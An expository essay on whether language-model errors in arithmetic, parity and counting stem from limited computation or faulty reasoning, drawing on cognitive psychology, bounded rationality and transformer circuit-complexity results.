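# Distinguishing Resource-Limited Incoherence from Genuine Reasoning Error in Language Models

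## What the question asks and how a language model computes

A language model is a program that produces text one piece at a time, each a likely continuation of the text before it. Developers train these programs on enormous collections of writing, and the largest now do work that used to require trained specialists, but they also fail at tasks that look trivial. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from December 2025, can write code for complex fluid-dynamics simulations. Yet *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (Sato, 2026) reports that it answered "odd" when asked whether the string 11000 has an odd or even number of 1s, and that it gave 127 × 82 as 10,314 instead of 10,414.

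Other models show the same unevenness. Bubeck, Sellke and Yin, in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), describe how GPT-5, running inside software for mathematical research, proved an inequality about trees (networks without loops) that had been open for years. The same set-up had made no progress on a few other open problems. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) contrasts the high scores of OpenAI's older o1 model on olympiad qualifiers with the trouble leading models still had counting the characters in a word. Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026), in *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, asked seven freely downloadable models, all well behind the frontier, to count the items in bracketed lists of 3 to 15 items. On lists of common English words, the best model was right 86% of the time and the worst 30%. In one comparison,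 Qwen 2.5-32B, a mid-sized model from Alibaba, was right on every ten-item list but on only 5% of the eleven-item lists.

When a language model makes an error, it may have had too little computation for the task, like a person given two seconds to multiply 127 by 82. Or something may be wrong with the way it reasons, and extra time would not help. A *resource-limited error* shrinks when the model gets more of some computational resource. A *genuine reasoning error* comes from a wrong procedure, a wrong representation (a pattern of internal activity that carries information the model can use), or poor use of the available computation, rather than from the size of the computational budget. A *persistent error* is defined by what an experimenter observes. It remains when a stated resource is increased over the range tested, whatever the cause.

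A wrong answer alone rarely shows what kind of error the model made, though some answers are suggestive. In Sato's tests of the Qwen2.5 family, the smallest model answered 2 to 1 × 1, which looks like addition or like no procedure at all. A much larger one answered 1,006 to 34 × 29, where the right answer is 986. GPT-5.2's answer of 10,314 is exactly the result of adding 10,160 and 254 without carrying into the hundreds. Sato interprets near misses of this sort as mistakes in executing a method that the model has largely right. That is plausible, but an answer that matches a dropped carry does not prove that the model was using a method that involves carrying.

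### Error and incoherence

An error is an answer that conflicts with the truth. *Incoherence* is a conflict among a model's own outputs: answers or probabilities that cannot all be right together. Suppose a model puts the chance of rain in Oslo tomorrow at 30% and, in reply to a separate question, the chance of rain and strong wind there at 40%. Every outcome with rain and wind is an outcome with rain, so for any A and B

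P(A and B) ≤ P(A).

The two figures break this rule, so they are incoherent, and we can tell this without knowing the weather. Tomorrow's weather cannot contradict either figure on its own, because a 30% chance of rain is compatible with both a wet day and a dry one.

A model can also be wrong without being incoherent. Suppose its answers are that 11000 contains an odd number of 1s, that it contains three 1s, and that 3 is odd. These answers are consistent, but the first two are false because 11000 contains two 1s.

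Consistency and accuracy are related when a question has a plain factual answer. If a model answers that a number is odd on one occasion and even on another, one of the answers must be false, although the contradiction does not show which. A tester without an answer key can therefore use contradictions to detect errors. Consistency does not guarantee accuracy, however, because the model could remove the contradiction by always giving the false answer.

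### Tokens, forward passes and reasoning

At first sight, the mistake on 11000 is hard to attribute to a shortage of computation. Computer scientists call this task parity, and *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives the obvious method for it, which is to keep one bit in memory, go through the string once, and flip the bit at every 1. For 11000, that means reading five characters and flipping the bit twice. But a language model does not automatically go through a string this way, and what "more computation" could mean depends on how the model does compute.

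A model reads and writes text in *tokens*, which are usually pieces of words. It produces each token with a *forward pass*, in which a stack of layers processes the tokens so far, one layer after another, and outputs a probability for every possible next token. The program picks one token, appends it to the text, and runs the same network again on the longer text. Sato illustrates this with 28 × 43. If each digit is one token, the first pass yields 1, the next pass, whose input includes that 1, yields 2, and two more passes yield 0 and 4.

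The computation per token is fixed in the sense that developers set the number of layers when they build the network, and that number is the same for 2 + 2 as for 127 × 82. A longer text adds some work, because the layers relate each token to earlier ones, but this work runs in parallel and does not increase the number of steps that must happen one after another. Long multiplication is also difficult because carries run from right to left, while the model writes the leading digit first. Without room for working, the model needs the effect of the carries before it has written any of the digits they come from.

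Theorists have proved limits on what one pass can compute, but these limits do not obviously rule out parity. *Reasoning About Reasoning* (Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues, 2026) uses a framework that measures how much information must cross from one part of the input to another. Parity is easy by this measure, so the framework gives no reason to expect a failure on 11000.

Language models usually work around their fixed depth by writing *reasoning tokens*, also called a chain of thought, before they answer. To compute 127 × 82, for example, a model might write that 127 × 80 is 10,160 and 127 × 2 is 254, and later forward passes take those results as input. Each extra reasoning token adds one more forward pass in sequence. Developers train reasoning models to write such text before answering, and a *reasoning budget*, either a hard limit or an effort setting, controls how much they write.

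Tomlinson and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 with reasoning on three tasks, including deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s has more 1s than 0s. The number of reasoning tokens grew roughly in proportion to the size of the problem, and performance dropped substantially when the token budget was too small. Errors that appear when an experimenter cuts the budget and disappear when it is restored are among the clearest cases of resource-limited error.

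In Sato's bracket test, the model had to decide whether a short string of parentheses balances. GPT-5.2-Thinking, the version that reasons before it answers, still often got this wrong in January 2026. Sato did not vary the amount of reasoning in this test, so the result shows that the error persists after some reasoning, but not that it would persist however much the model reasoned. For multiplication, Sato told the model to answer with only the integer, which keeps intermediate steps out of the answer itself.

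A forward pass ends in probabilities, which the program uses to choose the next token. *Greedy decoding* always takes the most likely token, so the same prompt gives the same answer, apart from small numerical differences between machines. *Random sampling* draws a token according to the probabilities, so the same prompt can get different answers. Ait Hou and colleagues examined these probabilities in Qwen 2.5-32B for lists of eleven items. After the first digit, 1, the model gave a probability of 0.885 to 2 and 0.111 to another 1. Greedy decoding would therefore produce 12 every time. Sampling in proportion to those probabilities would produce the right answer, 11, about one time in nine, and a vote among many samples would still return 12.

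### Four resources

Someone who suspects a shortage of computation can raise any of four things.

| Resource | What the experimenter changes | Which model does the work |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning length | The number of reasoning tokens before the answer | The same model |
| Number of samples | The number of separate attempts at one question | The same model |
| Size of step | How much of the task the model does in one go | The same model, on smaller tasks |
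| Size of model | The number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network | A different model |

Longer reasoning and more samples both use extra forward passes without changing the network. Longer reasoning adds them to a single chain, where later steps can build on earlier ones. Sampling adds separate chains without making any of them longer. The usual way to combine their answers is to return the most common one, a method called *self-consistency*.

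Splitting a problem into smaller steps, or *decomposition*, usually also increases the total computation. But somebody has to choose the steps, and a good choice gives the model part of the procedure. If a model gets 127 × 82 right after a person has listed the partial products to work out, the list may have helped as much as the extra passes.

Unlike the other resources, model size can't be changed without changing the network. A larger model does more arithmetic per token, but it was trained separately and may have learned a different method. Sato tested multiplication in seven Qwen2.5 models and measured each one's "zero-error horizon", the largest n such that the model gets every product of two numbers up to n right. The horizon was 0 for the model with half a billion parameters and 42 for the one with 72 billion. It did not rise steadily with size, since the 1.5-billion model reached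 20 and the 3-billion model only 15.

Sato also counted how often each multiplication appears in a large body of web text. That frequency had a correlation of 0.27 with getting the answer right in the smallest model, and 0.04 in the largest. Sato concludes that small models rely on memorised products and large ones on something closer to long multiplication. The correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because a model that is right 98.6% of the time makes few errors that could correlate with anything. But if the conclusion holds, the 72-billion-parameter model relies on a different method from the half-billion one, so its success does not show that the small model lacked only computation.

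### Norman and Bobrow's curve

Long before language models existed, psychologists classified failures by whether more resources would fix them. In 1975, Donald Norman and Daniel Bobrow published *On Data-Limited and Resource-Limited Processes*, a paper on human information processing that counted processing effort, memory capacity and communication channels as resources. Performance is *resource-limited* in their sense if more attention would improve it, according to *Time Sharing*, a page of lecture notes from Hanover College. It is *data-limited* when more resources no longer help because the quality of the data limits performance. The limit may come from the incoming signal, such as a faint voice on a bad telephone line, or from what the person has in memory.

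Norman and Bobrow plotted this as a curve of performance against resources, called the performance-resource function. Smith (2003), in *Course Handout*, describes an idealised version. Nothing happens until resources reach the minimum the task needs. Performance then jumps and climbs. It may level off until there are enough resources for another rise, and it finally goes flat where the data become the limit. The labels apply to parts of the curve more than to tasks, since, as Smith quotes from Norman and Bobrow's paper, "most processes have both data-limited and resource-limited regions".

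Navon and Gopher (1977), in *On the Economy of the Human Processing System*, put the same idea as an equation:

P = f(STP, R)

P is performance and R is the resources invested. STP stands for "subject-task parameters", meaning everything about the task, the surroundings and the performer that investing more resources does not change. Their example is a person counting roosters and hens in a barnyard. The person cannot change the light or their own skill at telling a rooster from a hen, but can decide how much attention and working memory to give to the count.

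For a language model, R is the number of reasoning tokens or samples, and the subject-task parameters are the prompt and what the network learned in training. Using more reasoning tokens or samples moves a model along its curve. A larger model has a different curve, and splitting the task also changes the curve because it changes the task.

Navon and Gopher also distinguish the resources a system supplies from its capacity. In their idealised system, supply matches the task's demand, up to the system's full capacity. A reasoning model may supply less than this. It may have a large budget but stop after a few dozen tokens with the problem unsolved. That failure is poor use of the available computation, even if it looks like a shortage from outside.

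Such a curve can be flat before the minimum, on a plateau halfway up, or at the end. An experimenter who raises a budget fourfold and sees no change may be on any of these stretches, so a report of a persistent error should always state the range of budgets tested. The final flat stretch also has several possible causes. Navon and Gopher count skill and practice among the fixed parameters, alongside the quality of the signal, so a model with a faulty procedure and a model with a garbled prompt would both level off. A "data-limited" failure is therefore not necessarily a genuine reasoning error, and it is a separate question whether either kind of limit excuses the failure.

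Results from list-counting models show why the cause of a flat stretch needs separate evidence. Ait Hou and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple statistical readout, to estimate the number of items in a list from a model's internal activity. When the model's answer was wrong, the probe still recovered the true count in 85 to 96% of cases, against about 7% for a control with shuffled labels. Neither an illegible prompt nor a missing count therefore explains most of these errors, although the probe's success does not prove that the rest of the network could have used the count in that form.

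## When a limit excuses a failure

Ideal coherence is the strictest standard for a set of beliefs. In its logical form, it rules out believing both a statement and its negation, or any larger set of statements that cannot all be true. In its probabilistic form, it requires *credences* to obey the laws of probability, where a credence is a number between 0 and 1 for how strongly someone believes a statement. Someone with a credence of 0.9 in rain must have a credence of 0.1 in no rain. The standard applies no matter how much work it takes to find and remove a conflict.

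*Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual argument for the probabilistic form, which comes from the philosopher James Joyce. The argument scores credences by their squared distance from the truth, counting a true statement as 1 and a false one as 0, so lower is better. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.9 in rain and 0.6 in no rain. If it rains, the score is (1 − 0.9)² + (0 − 0.6)² = 0.37. If it stays dry, the score is 0.97. The coherent credences 0.65 and 0.35 would have scored 0.245 and 0.845, which is better in both cases. Joyce proved that for every incoherent set of credences, some coherent set scores better whatever the facts are.

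### The case for a weaker standard

Nobody can meet the ideal in full. One way to check a set of beliefs for consistency is to try every combination of true and false for its basic claims. With 100 basic claims there are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ combinations, and a machine checking a billion per second would need about 40 trillion years. Better methods are much faster on many sets of beliefs, but no known method is fast on all of them.

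The philosopher Christopher Cherniak responded in *Minimal Rationality* (1986) by lowering the requirement. A minimally rational agent makes some, but not necessarily all, of the inferences its beliefs and goals call for, and removes some, but not necessarily all, of its contradictions. Russell and Subramanian point out in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995) that this sets a lower bound on a rational agent's reasoning powers. This bound doesn't specify how well an agent with a given amount of computation ought to do.

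Russell and Subramanian's answer is *bounded optimality*. Let V be the value an agent achieves, on average, over a set of environments E. A perfectly rational agent follows the best of all possible rules f for turning observations into actions:

f_opt = argmax_f V(f, E)

A bounded-optimal agent has a machine M and runs the best of the programs l that M can run:

l_opt = argmax_l V(l, M, E)

In timed chess, a program that searched every line to the end of the game would find the best move but lose on time. The bounded-optimal program is the one that scores best under tournament conditions on a given computer, and it will sometimes play a bad move.

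Lieder and Griffiths (2020) apply a similar idea to people in *Resource-rational analysis*. They treat human thinking as the best use of limited computational resources, and try to reconcile the mind's impressive abilities with its apparent irrationality. *Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning* (2021) gives the measure for this approach as the expected reward from a strategy minus the expected cost of its computation. On this view, a bias can be worthwhile if the reward lost to its errors is less than the cost of the computation needed to prevent them.

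Resource rationality excuses more than bounded optimality with a fixed deadline does, because it can excuse errors that the reasoner had time to fix. Suppose that a right answer earns 1 point and each second of thinking subtracts 0.08. One procedure gets 70% of questions right in 7 seconds each, and another gets all of them right in 12. The faster procedure averages 0.70 − 0.56 = 0.14 points per question and the perfect one 1.00 − 0.96 = 0.04, so a resource-rational agent uses the faster one and is wrong 30% of the time. The choice depends on the time penalty. If each second subtracted only 0.01, the perfect procedure would win by 0.88 to 0.63.

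Researchers may be tempted to choose the penalty for computation, or the list of available strategies, so that whatever people do comes out as optimal. Rahnev (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis vs. resource-rational humans*, objects that researchers sometimes turn a method for modeling the mind into a claim that people really are resource-rational. The same caution applies to a language model that stops reasoning early. Its developers may have trained it to save tokens, but this does not show that it stopped at a sensible point.

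### Splitting the shortfall

A limit can excuse a reasoner without improving its answers. The credences of 0.9 and 0.6 are less accurate than 0.65 and 0.35, however long the reasoner had to correct them. The main defense of ideal norms is that they measure how far a reasoner falls short even when nobody can blame it. A weaker standard on its own loses this information. A pocket calculator and a supercomputer could both be bounded-optimal and get full marks, although the supercomputer gives far better answers.

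We can keep both standards by using the bounded optimum as a marker between the ideal and what the reasoner did:

total shortfall = (ideal − best achievable within budget B) + (best achievable within B − actual performance)

The best achievable score cancels out, so the equation always holds. It is useful because it separates the excused part (the first bracket) from the avoidable part (the second).

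Russell and Subramanian describe three procedures with quality 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 that take 2, 5 and 7 seconds respectively. They prove that, with a known deadline, the best program runs the highest-quality procedure that finishes in time. We can extend their example by defining quality as the share of questions answered correctly and adding a perfect procedure that takes 12 seconds. We can also add an agent that always runs the two-second procedure and then stops.

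| Budget | Best achievable | Actual | Total shortfall | Excused | Avoidable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 seconds | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 10 seconds | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 15 seconds | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |

The agent's answers are the same in every row, but the limit excuses less of its shortfall as the budget grows. At 15 seconds the budget is adequate, so the whole shortfall comes from wasting it. The same is true of a reasoning model that stops early with most of its budget unused. How often models waste their budgets has to be measured, but in *$R^3$-Bench* (2026) only one of six flagship models passed a 50% reference rate for strategy changes that respond to new evidence and the remaining budget.

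The best achievable score is hard to find for a real model, and it depends on what we hold fixed. If we treat the trained network as part of the machine, then a faulty procedure it learned in training counts as a limit, and the formula excuses the errors we are trying to identify. It makes more sense to hold the architecture and budget fixed and count the learned parameters as part of the program, as Russell and Subramanian's definition suggests. Nobody knows how well the best possible parameters would do. But if the same model scores 80% with one prompt and 50% with another, on the same questions and budget, then at least 30 points of the lower score's shortfall were avoidable.

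### Four explanations for a wrong answer

Psychologists have sorted human errors in much the same way. In *Individual Differences in Reasoning* (2000), Keith Stanovich and Richard West distinguished four explanations for an answer that departs from a norm. The person may have made a performance error, meaning a passing lapse of attention or memory. The problem may have exceeded the person's computational limitations. The experimenter may have applied the wrong norm. Or the person may have read the task differently and given a good answer to the question as they understood it.

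Computational limitations belong in the excused part of the formula and lapses in the avoidable part. A wrong norm means that the experimenter has misstated the ideal. If the person read the task differently, the score measures success at something the person was not trying to do. The formula still returns numbers in both of these cases, but they don't measure what they were meant to.

Stanovich and West distinguished the explanations by looking at who gave the normative answer. They gave students a range of reasoning problems and measured their cognitive ability by their scores on the SAT, an American college entrance test. If all errors were random lapses, a student's mistakes on one task would not predict mistakes on another, but scores on many of the tasks were correlated. If the norm is right and some students lack the capacity to follow it, more able students should come closer to it,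 as they did on syllogisms, for example. If the experimenter has the wrong norm, or the problem has a sensible alternative reading, the correlation between ability and normative answers should vanish or reverse, as it did on some base-rate problems.

SAT scores are imperfect evidence of capacity, because students with high scores may also have learned more logic and statistics. Stanovich and West also found that habits of thought, such as openness to contrary evidence, predicted performance after they controlled for SAT scores. Since students with equal scores still differed in how well they reasoned, lack of capacity can't be the whole explanation.

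### Competence and performance in language models

Linguists make a related distinction between *competence*, an underlying ability, and *performance*, how well that ability shows on a given occasion. *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) adapts this distinction to machines. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour matches a standard of success, and competence is its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. An *auxiliary factor* is something outside the tested ability that keeps performance below competence.

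A task can introduce such a factor by requiring an extra skill. Millière and Rathkopf discuss a dispute over letter-string analogies, in which a model sees how one string of letters changes and has to change another in the same way. Lewis and Mitchell found that models did worse when the alphabet was scrambled, and concluded that the models lack a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that a scrambled alphabet requires the model to count positions, and that difficulty with counting is a separate weakness. Both sides accept the scores but disagree about whether keeping track of positions in an unfamiliar order is part of reasoning by analogy or a separate skill that the task also requires.

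Another kind of auxiliary factor is a *test-time bottleneck*, a limit on how much computation a model can do when it answers. Geiping and colleagues built an experimental model, Huginn-0125, that can repeat some of its internal processing before it produces a word. One test was to complete a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in mason jars and "had to get larger jars because the ____ were too big". After a few repetitions, the model gave "jars" a higher probability than "glow sticks". After more repetitions, it gave the correct answer, "glow sticks", the higher probability. The network and the question stayed the same, so the early mistake counts as part of the shortfall that the limit excuses.

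Millière and Rathkopf also describe *mechanistic interference*, where one process inside a network disrupts another. Small networks trained on modular addition, which wraps around like the hours on a clock, can develop a general method while leftover memorised answers still cause errors on new sums. More computation would not obviously prevent these errors. The loss is avoidable in the formula's sense because the network applies a sound method poorly, even though it has the underlying competence.

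This account depends heavily on what "under ideal conditions" means. If critics can add any helpful condition they like, they can explain away any failure, since a model will also succeed when its prompt contains the answer. Millière and Rathkopf propose that a factor is auxiliary if the cause of the failure lies in parts of the system that do not contribute to its successes. This rule is reasonable, but applying it usually requires looking inside the network, because scores alone cannot show whether a factor is auxiliary.

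### Asking a model and measuring it

Some auxiliary demands are easier to isolate. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) compares two ways of testing what a model has learned about language. One is to check whether the model gives "are" a higher probability than "is" after "The keys to the cabinet". The other is to put the phrase inside a question about which word is most likely to come next. The question also requires the model to interpret a request and report on its own predictions.

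Hu and Levy tested six models on word prediction, the plausibility of sentence endings, and grammar. The models are now several generations old, three from Google's Flan-T5 family and three from OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 line. Measuring a model's probabilities directly nearly always gave the best results, and its answers to prompts matched those measurements less closely as the task moved further from next-word prediction. A model that picks the wrong sentence when asked about grammar may still assign the grammatical sentence a higher probability.

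In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) asked whether extra demands hurt weaker models more, as they do young children. They tested 13 freely downloadable models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, none fine-tuned after the initial training on text. For grammar and word prediction, they compared asking the model a question with measuring its probabilities directly. For number-pattern analogies and trick problems, they compared having the model write out an answer with a forced choice, which takes the answer from a given set to which the model assigns the highest probability. The *demand gap* is how much better a model does in the easier format.

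The gap shrank as models grew, though it stayed roughly flat in one model family, Pythia. The interaction between model size and format was statistically significant for analogies (p = 0.009), word prediction (p = 0.005) and, narrowly, grammar (p = 0.046), but not for the trick problems. Hu and Frank also tested one 7-billion-parameter model at ten stages of training and found that its abilities appeared earlier in the easier format.

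The grammar result is good evidence that the question format hides an ability, because pure guessing scores 50% under either method. The analogy result is weaker evidence, because a model with no ability can guess some forced choices correctly but will almost never write out the right digits by luck. Guessing could therefore explain part of the gap in weak models. In both cases, the easier format tests the same network in a different way without giving it more computation, so it reveals a measurement problem rather than a shortage of resources.

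The trick problems suggest that Stanovich and West's method can mislead when applied to language models. In one, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, the chair costs $10 more than the coat, and the model has to give the price of the coat. The answer is $1.50, but $3 comes to mind first. Larger models strongly preferred the intuitive answers. The smallest models mostly gave neither answer, though they slightly preferred the correct one to the intuitive one. In people, this pattern would suggest that the norm is wrong or that the more able people read the task differently. But the norm here is arithmetic, which nobody disputes, and the larger models may simply have learned a common human mistake better.

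The linguist Roni Katzir rejects this way of excusing models. In a 2023 reply to a defence of language models as theories of human language, quoted by Hu and Levy, he argues that "when they fail it is their competence that is at fault". A person who loses track of a long sentence can recover with more time, but for a language model, he writes, "further time and resources are of no use". Hu and Levy take him to mean that the network and the preceding text fix the probabilities for the next word, and that the model computes them in full every time, so extra time would not change them.

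That is true of a single forward pass with a fixed prompt, but not of models that write reasoning tokens, because each token changes the input to the next pass. Hu and Levy note that examples in the prompt or a written chain of reasoning can correct an error. They would locate competence in the probabilities a model assigns to sentences, and performance in its replies to questions. But competence may lie deeper than those probabilities. In the list-counting study by Ait Hou and colleagues, the probabilities could favour a wrong count, although a probe could usually recover the right one. On Hu and Levy's proposal, this error is a failure of competence, but someone who locates competence deeper in the network could call it a failure of performance.

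### Whether the norms apply at all

Everything so far assumes that a language model can be irrational. Hofweber and colleagues point out that a person with contradictory beliefs is irrational, but a toaster is *arational*, because the norms of rationality do not apply to it. They then ask which description fits a language model.

Their answer depends on whether the model has beliefs. A belief is defective just because it is false, whereas there is nothing wrong with imagining something false. The internal states of a model trained only to predict text may represent the world, but truth is not their standard of success. The training text contains contradictions, and a model that reproduces them does what it was trained to do. Hofweber and colleagues therefore class such models as arational in general. Developers usually also train models on human ratings, which reward truthful answers among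 other things. Hofweber and colleagues argue that this can give a model's internal states the function of being true. If it does, Joyce's accuracy argument applies to the model as it does to a person.

The argument is weakest where it moves from what training rewarded to what a state is for. Hofweber and colleagues concede that human raters reward what they believe to be true, not necessarily what is true. A sceptic could add that the ratings also reward being pleasant and concise, and that nothing singles out truth as the purpose. Someone who rejects the argument can still require a model to be consistent for practical reasons, just as a thermometer has to be accurate. An inconsistent model would then be faulty as a tool, but not irrational.

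To test a model's credences, one first has to define them. Hofweber and colleagues take the probability that the model assents when someone asks whether p is the case, and divide it by the probability that it either assents or dissents:

cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p))

If forms of "yes" have a total probability of 0.72, forms of "no" have 0.08, and evasive replies take up the rest, the credence is 0.72 / 0.80 = 0.9. The definition doesn't require the credences in p and not-p to add up to 1, so a tester can use it to detect incoherence. But it relies on the model's replies to questions, a format that Hu and Levy found unreliable for grammar. Clashing credences might reflect trouble with a negated question.

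The usual norm for revising beliefs is Bayesian updating, which specifies how much each new piece of evidence should shift a credence. Hofweber and colleagues think it does not yet apply to most language models, because it is unclear what counts as evidence for them. When developers edit a fact in a network, the model has not responded to a reason. The coherence norms still apply to the result, so the model's other beliefs ought to fit the new one. Documents in a prompt look more like evidence than an edit does, so their argument seems weaker for models that people routinely ask to read and weigh sources.

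Even where the norms apply, incoherence is hard to interpret. A model trained for truthfulness has also learned from inconsistent text, so its contradictions may be a failure of rationality or a faithful copy of the data. Hofweber and colleagues propose to separate the two by training a new model on text whose consistency the experimenters control. They report early results from such an experiment, in which the model's probabilities tracked the degree of incoherence in its training text. Some of a model's incoherence may therefore come from its training text, and a larger reasoning budget would not remove that source.

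## What a transformer can and cannot compute in one pass

Some errors come from a network's design rather than its training text, and theorists can predict a few of these without running a model. Nearly all large language models are *transformers*. In each layer of a transformer, a mechanism called attention lets every position in the text use what the layer below computed for earlier positions. A result first computed in layer 5 therefore cannot be used before layer 6. If each step of a task needs the previous step's result, all the steps must fit into the network's fixed number of layers, unless the network can merge some of them.

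A transformer can often merge steps that a person would do in sequence. A person might count the 1s in a string one character at a time, but a single attention layer can average over all the characters at once to get the proportion of 1s. Tasks are harder for a transformer when their steps are difficult to merge in this way.

### Circuits of constant depth

To find out which tasks those are, theorists compare a transformer with a Boolean circuit, a network of simple gates that operate on 0s and 1s. A circuit's depth is the largest number of gates that a signal passes through on its way to the output. The class *TC0* contains the problems that circuits can solve with a constant depth, however long the input, and a number of gates that grows no faster than some power of the input length. Besides AND, OR and NOT, these circuits have threshold gates, which count the 1s among any number of inputs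 and compare the count with a fixed number. For example, a gate that tests for "at most three" outputs 0 on 110011, which has four 1s. A TC0 circuit can therefore do many simple operations in parallel, including counting, but only a fixed number of steps in sequence.

*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proved that a single pass of a log-precision transformer can solve only problems in TC0. Log precision means that the number of bits in each of the network's internal numbers is proportional to the logarithm of the input length. This is enough to give every token its own address, since 20 bits cover about a million tokens. The proof holds for every setting of the parameters, so training cannot remove the limit. Merrill and Sabharwal attribute the limit to the fact that transformers process all positions in parallel, which is also what makes them practical to train at a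 huge scale.

*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) notes that TC0 includes sorting, multiplication, division and parity. The theorem therefore does not explain why GPT-5.2 miscounted the 1s in 11000 or got 127 × 82 wrong.

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves a stricter limit under a stricter model of arithmetic, in which numbers have a fixed length and the network rounds after every addition. One pass of such a network stays within AC0, the class without threshold gates, which does not contain parity. Whether one pass can compute parity on arbitrarily long strings therefore depends on the model of rounding. In either model, one pass can compute parity on five-character strings, since a circuit can store the answers to all 32 of them.

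### Five cups

Suppose that five cups hold balls A to E, someone repeatedly swaps the contents of two cups, and the task is to work out which ball each cup holds at the end. Starting from ABCDE, swapping cups 1 and 2 gives BACDE, and then swapping cups 2 and 3 gives BCADE. The same swaps in the opposite order give CABDE. Counting how often each swap occurred is therefore not enough to solve this task, unlike parity, which depends only on the number of 1s.

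Applying 1,024 swaps one by one takes 1,024 dependent steps. A faster method merges neighbouring swaps in pairs, then merges the resulting rearrangements in pairs, and so on, finishing in 10 rounds. Circuits with two-input gates can do this at a depth proportional to the logarithm of the number of swaps. The class of problems that such circuits can solve at logarithmic depth, with a reasonable number of gates, is called *NC1*. The number of rounds grows with the number of swaps, reaching 20 for a million swaps, but a trained network has the same number of layers for every input.

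Nobody has ruled out a cleverer method that uses a fixed number of rounds. David Barrington proved in the 1980s that composing permutations (rearrangements) of five objects is as hard as any problem in NC1, so a constant-depth circuit for tracking five cups would yield one for every other problem in the class. Theorists widely believe that no such circuit exists (TC0 ≠ NC1), but they have no proof. The claim that one pass cannot track five cups through arbitrarily many swaps depends on this assumption. With four cups or fewer, the problem breaks down into counting problems and is in TC0.

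Even with the assumption, the basic theorem rules out only a network that is always right, so it still allows one that gets one series in a billion wrong. He and colleagues derive a result closer to what an experimenter measures. Their task is to compute the product of a random series drawn from the group A5, the 60 arrangements of five objects that an even number of swaps can produce. Under a slightly stronger form of the assumption, once the series is long enough, no circuit of a given depth and size does noticeably better than guessing, which is right one time in 60.

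Writing down each state removes the obstacle. If a model writes BACDE after the first swap and BCADE after the second, each new arrangement depends only on the previous one and the next swap, so step 1,000 is no harder than step 1. Li and colleagues describe this as resetting the depth of the intermediate result to zero, because the result re-enters the network at the bottom layer. A row of dots would not have the same effect, because dots give the network more positions to work with but carry no result from one pass to the next.

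Small trained networks behave much as the theory predicts. Li and colleagues trained transformers to compose permutations of five numbers and report one number of the result. The models mostly scored about 20%, which is chance, when they answered directly, but even shallow models could do the task when they wrote out the steps. The written steps also gave these models more to learn from, so Li and colleagues trained another set to predict every partial result without feeding those results back in. These models did not solve the task well, so the extra training signal cannot explain the difference.

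He and colleagues found that, in one pass on A5, networks with 2, 4 and 8 layers could track up to about 8, 30 and 110 elements. A network can thus take more steps of the task than it has layers. Going from 4 layers to 8 multiplied the number of elements by less than 4, well short of the 16-fold increase that four extra rounds of merging would give in the pairwise method. Models trained to write each running product were right on every length tested, up to 128. When He and colleagues replaced the written products with filler, random tokens or a fixed template, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, in line with the 1.7% expected from guessing.

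### How many steps have to be written

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how a transformer's power grows with the number of tokens it writes before answering. Let CoT(t) be the problems that some transformer can solve with t(n) such tokens on an input of length n. Let TIME(t) be the problems that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can solve in about t(n) steps, and SPACE(s) those it can solve with about s(n) cells of memory. Then

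TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ SPACE(t(n) + log n)

The left side holds because a transformer can simulate one step of the machine per token. It writes each change to the machine's memory as a token and uses attention to find the most recent entry for any cell. This construction needs a slightly non-standard transformer. The right side holds because a machine with room for the written tokens and a small workspace can run the transformer.

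| Written steps | Example for n = 1,000 | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | About 10 | Little or nothing beyond one pass |
| Linear | About 1,000 | Every task that needs a fixed number of states, including the five cups |
| Polynomial | 1,000,000, if the number is n² | Exactly the problems a computer can solve in polynomial time |

Li and colleagues explain why the top row holds. If a model writes ten tokens that are each 0 or 1, there are only 1,024 possible chains. A circuit can try them all in parallel and keep the one in which every token is what the network would have written. This takes more gates but only a constant amount of extra depth. With 1,000 tokens there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ chains, which is too many to try. Merrill and Sabharwal use different assumptions about arithmetic, which allow for a small gain from logarithmic chains. But under standard complexity assumptions,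 a transformer with such chains still cannot determine whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way links.

For longer chains, Li and colleagues prove that T written steps are enough to imitate any circuit with T gates, because the model can write the output of one gate at a time. A shorter chain might also be enough. In *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for the minimum length, using an idealised transformer in which each attention head (one of the parallel units in an attention layer) takes information from a single position. They proved that for parity, the chain must grow at least in proportion to the length of the string.

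The proof fixes some of the input bits so that the attention heads attend only to them. If the chain is short, fixing a fraction of the bits determines every written token and the final answer, while many bits remain free. Flipping any free bit changes the parity but not the answer, so the answer must be wrong for some strings. The proof does not assume that TC0 ≠ NC1. It also shows that, for tasks with a fixed number of states, this kind of transformer either needs no chain or needs one that grows at least linearly with input length.

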